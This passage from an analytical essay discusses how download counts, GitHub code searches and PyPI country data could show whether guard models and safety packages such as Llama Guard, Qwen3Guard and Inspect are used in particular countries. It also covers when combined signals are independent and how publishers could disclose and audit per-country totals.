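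*Generate with CodeXHug* (Palombo, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader search of GitHub for the names of 17,760 heavily downloaded models. It found 7,325 of them, or 41%, in 71,748 Python repositories. Half of the models found appeared in six files or fewer, while the most popular appeared in more than 800 projects each. The search has false positives, because a file can name a model without using it. Some repositories named more than a hundred models, and at least one of these was a tool for downloading models in bulk.

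Two other studies directly measured how downloads relate to different signs of reuse. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared downloads with the number of models that people had fine-tuned from each of the 15,000 most popular models, and found a weak positive correlation. On the best-fit line, a model with a thousand times as many downloads as another has less than three times as many derivatives.

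*The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) looked at Spaces, the Hub's demos, in October 2023. The number of demos that used a model correlated at 0.29 with its downloads and 0.66 with its likes, where 1 is a perfect match. Squaring these correlations suggests that downloads account for about 8% of the variation in demo use and likes for about 44%. Likes therefore seem to be the better measure of demo use, though people often find a model through its demo and like it afterwards. A company that runs a guard model on private servers has no particular reason to try the demo or like the model.

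The same gap exists for ordinary software. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) examined npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and found that 62% of packages weren't used in any external repository. Its measures of popularity also gave different results.

None of these studies reports separate results for guard models or for users' countries, but the methods would work for both. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) still uses the patterns from *PeaTMOSS*, linking GitHub projects to models on the Hub to study their licences. An analyst could search GitHub for code that loads Qwen3Guard, look up who owns each repository and keep the owners whose employer or headquarters is known. One American product that loaded Qwen3Guard to screen its users' messages would be better evidence of American use than any download total.

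A search for Python code that loads Qwen3Guard would miss many users. People who follow the vLLM guide start the model with a typed command, so the search wouldn't find them. Companies also tend to keep the code around a safety filter private. Finding nothing would therefore have a likelihood ratio close to one, like the missing fine-tune in the first example.

### Python packages have country data

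The public can get country data for safety tools that are Python packages. Developers usually install these packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), which publishes a record of each download through Google's BigQuery service, according to PyPI's *BigQuery Datasets*.

PyPI's download records include the downloader's country. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* omits it from a short list of columns, but a user in the forum thread *How to get download stats of Python package from different countries?* found a field called `country_code`, and a sample query in MotherDuck's *PyPi Data* groups downloads by it. ClickPy is a website built on these records. According to its description, as reproduced by ecosyste.ms, the published data obscure the internet address and keep only the country it belongs to.

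PyPI gives everyone a version of the download data that Hugging Face sells to publishers. PyPI's data also includes the program that made each download, so an analyst can remove many automated downloads.

Inspect, the British government's testing framework, is a good example of a safety package. Pepy's *inspect-ai* gave it 3,685,829 downloads in 30 days in August 2026, and 115.5 million in all. That is about 1,700 monthly downloads for each of its 2,170 GitHub stars, so repeated installation by software probably accounts for most of them. The page doesn't break the figure down by country, but anyone with a Google account can do it with a query like this:

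```sql
SELECT country_code, COUNT(*) AS downloads
FROM `bigquery-public-data.pypi.file_downloads`
WHERE file.project = 'inspect-ai'
  AND DATE(timestamp) BETWEEN
    DATE_SUB(CURRENT_DATE(), INTERVAL 30 DAY) AND CURRENT_DATE()
GROUP BY country_code
ORDER BY downloads DESC
```

The result would be hard to interpret for China, because many developers there install packages from a mirror. Tsinghua University and Alibaba both run mirrors of PyPI. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) lists another at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. It also lists Ruby package mirrors at Tsinghua and Alibaba.

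A mirror of this kind downloads each new release once and then serves its own copy. According to PyPI Stats' *FAQs*, mirrors don't report downloads of that copy to PyPI, so they probably make PyPI's counts too low for popular packages and too high for rarely used ones. Suppose Inspect publishes 20 releases in a month, each with two files, and two Chinese mirrors copy them all. PyPI then records 80 downloads from China, whether nobody there installs Inspect from the mirrors or 100,000 people do.

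PyPI Stats excludes known mirrors from its breakdowns, which is sensible for most purposes. For China, though, this removes the mirrors' 80 downloads without adding the 100,000 users who install through them, so the figures cover only people who install directly from PyPI.

Rented servers distort the other countries' figures. In the talk *PyPI in the face*, Estève reported that more than half of one day's downloads of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning package, came from machines running Amazon Linux, the operating system that Amazon makes for its cloud. Those downloads were most likely counted under the country of a data centre. In an old set of sample results for all packages on PyPI, the United States had 65% of downloads, Ireland 3.9% and China 2.9%. Ireland doesn't have more programmers than China, but it has many data centres, which can raise its share of downloads.

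Download counts can overstate how many people use a small package. In March 2025, about a third of the downloads of skore, a new package from Estève's company, came from the mirroring program bandersnatch. Only 29% came from pip and uv, the two programs that people normally use to install packages. A new safety package with 50 downloads from China could easily have no users there.

The country codes are useful but must be read with the same care as Hugging Face's request logs. Several thousand downloads of Inspect from China, made with pip over many days, would be decent evidence that people there use it, but 80 downloads by mirrors would be evidence only that the mirrors work.

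### When signals share a cause

We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if the signals are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one signal doesn't help to predict the others. If downloads, likes and GitHub stars were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 27, enough to raise the chance that the claim is true from 20% to 87%.

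Downloads, model trees and forks usually aren't independent signals, because a well-publicised release can add to all three within a week. Suppose the chance of such publicity is 60% if American developers use the tool and 20% if they don't, and that publicity always produces all three signals while nothing else does. Each signal is then three times as likely if American developers use the tool as if they don't, and so are all three together. An analyst who began with a 20% chance of American use would raise it to 43% after seeing the first signal and learn nothing more from the other two.

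In general, the second signal's ratio has to take the first into account:

$$LR(E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H, E_1)}$$

If publicity explains both signals, the last fraction is close to one.

In *The ATOM Report*'s data, one model release probably raised two apparent signs of growing use. Qwen's monthly downloads rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, and its share of new derivatives reached 69% in February. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, and the report warns that the release may have exaggerated Qwen's lead in downloads. People try new models and publish adapted versions soon after a release, so the two figures would probably have risen together even if few of those people kept using the model.

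Good documentation could also raise both downloads and likes. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on the Hub, found that popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program trained on features like these would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time when popularity was defined by downloads, and 85% when it was defined by likes. A company with a good documentation team could therefore do well on both measures without having more users in any particular country. The study shows a correlation, so popular models may also get better documentation because people use them.

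One signal could also cause another, for example if developers choose a package because many others seem to have downloaded it. Shen and Sood tested this by using a script to raise the download counts of randomly chosen new Python packages from a median of about 20 to about 100. Three months later, they found no detectable effect on further downloads or GitHub activity. This makes it less likely that downloads drive other signals for small packages, though 100 downloads may be too few to influence developers. Publicity could still raise several signals at once.

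Signals are more convincing together when they arose for different reasons. The Qwen Team tested Llama Guard because it needed a baseline for its own model, and the GitCode user ran it to test a Huawei chip. Neither test seems to have led to the other, and no single news story seems to have prompted both. Together they leave very little doubt that people in China have run Llama Guard. They are hardly evidence that any Chinese company filters its chatbot with it, because both tests would be just as likely if no company did.

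Several signals from one person, such as the three Llama Guard adapters from a single account, should usually count as one.

### What publishers could disclose

A publisher with request logs could release monthly totals by country without identifying anyone. For Llama Guard 3 8B, Meta could publish the number of accounts in each country that downloaded the model, along with the raw number of requests. It could also report requests from known test software separately.

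Leaving out small numbers doesn't fully protect people. If Meta published a worldwide total of 5,000 accounts and a figure for every country except Iceland, anyone could find Iceland's by subtraction. To prevent this, Meta would have to combine at least two small countries into one figure and make sure the combined figure wasn't too small either. Rounding to the nearest 50 would also help, because a rise from 1,000 accounts to 1,001 might otherwise show that a particular person had just downloaded the model.

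This kind of disclosure has precedents. PyPI publishes far more detail, and GitHub publishes quarterly country data for all its public activity. *The AI Community Building the Future?* recommends that Hugging Face take inspiration from GitHub and publish more data on how people develop open models. Publishing a figure for China carries an extra risk. A total of several hundred accounts wouldn't identify anybody, but it could draw officials' attention to how many people bypass the block, so a publisher might reasonably give only a broad range.

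If Meta reported that 900 accounts in China had downloaded Llama Guard, the Chinese government could check parts of that claim. If Meta also released raw requests by country, they should add up to roughly the total on the model's public page for the same 30 days. Officials could ask large Chinese companies whether they had downloaded the model. They could also have 200 new accounts download it from machines in China during one month and check whether Meta's next count for China rose by about 200. Meta would first have to approve those accounts, because Llama Guard is gated.

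The test would detect omitted downloads more easily than invented ones. If Meta counted the 200 test accounts correctly but also added 500 invented downloads every month, the total would still rise by 200. If Meta had moved those 500 from another country, the sum across countries wouldn't reveal it either. Publishers have a motive to exaggerate, because foreign users make a model look important. They could also publish totals only in good months, so committing to a schedule beforehand would help.

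Hugging Face could publish the totals itself, or let an independent auditor recalculate them from the logs. The auditor would see codes in place of user IDs and internet addresses, so this wouldn't have to expose the users. It would work less well if the other government distrusted the auditor or Hugging Face, an American company.

Even if reported honestly, a total of 900 would leave out people in China who used a VPN or ModelScope. Alibaba could publish the ModelScope figure, but then the American government would have to decide whether to trust Alibaba.
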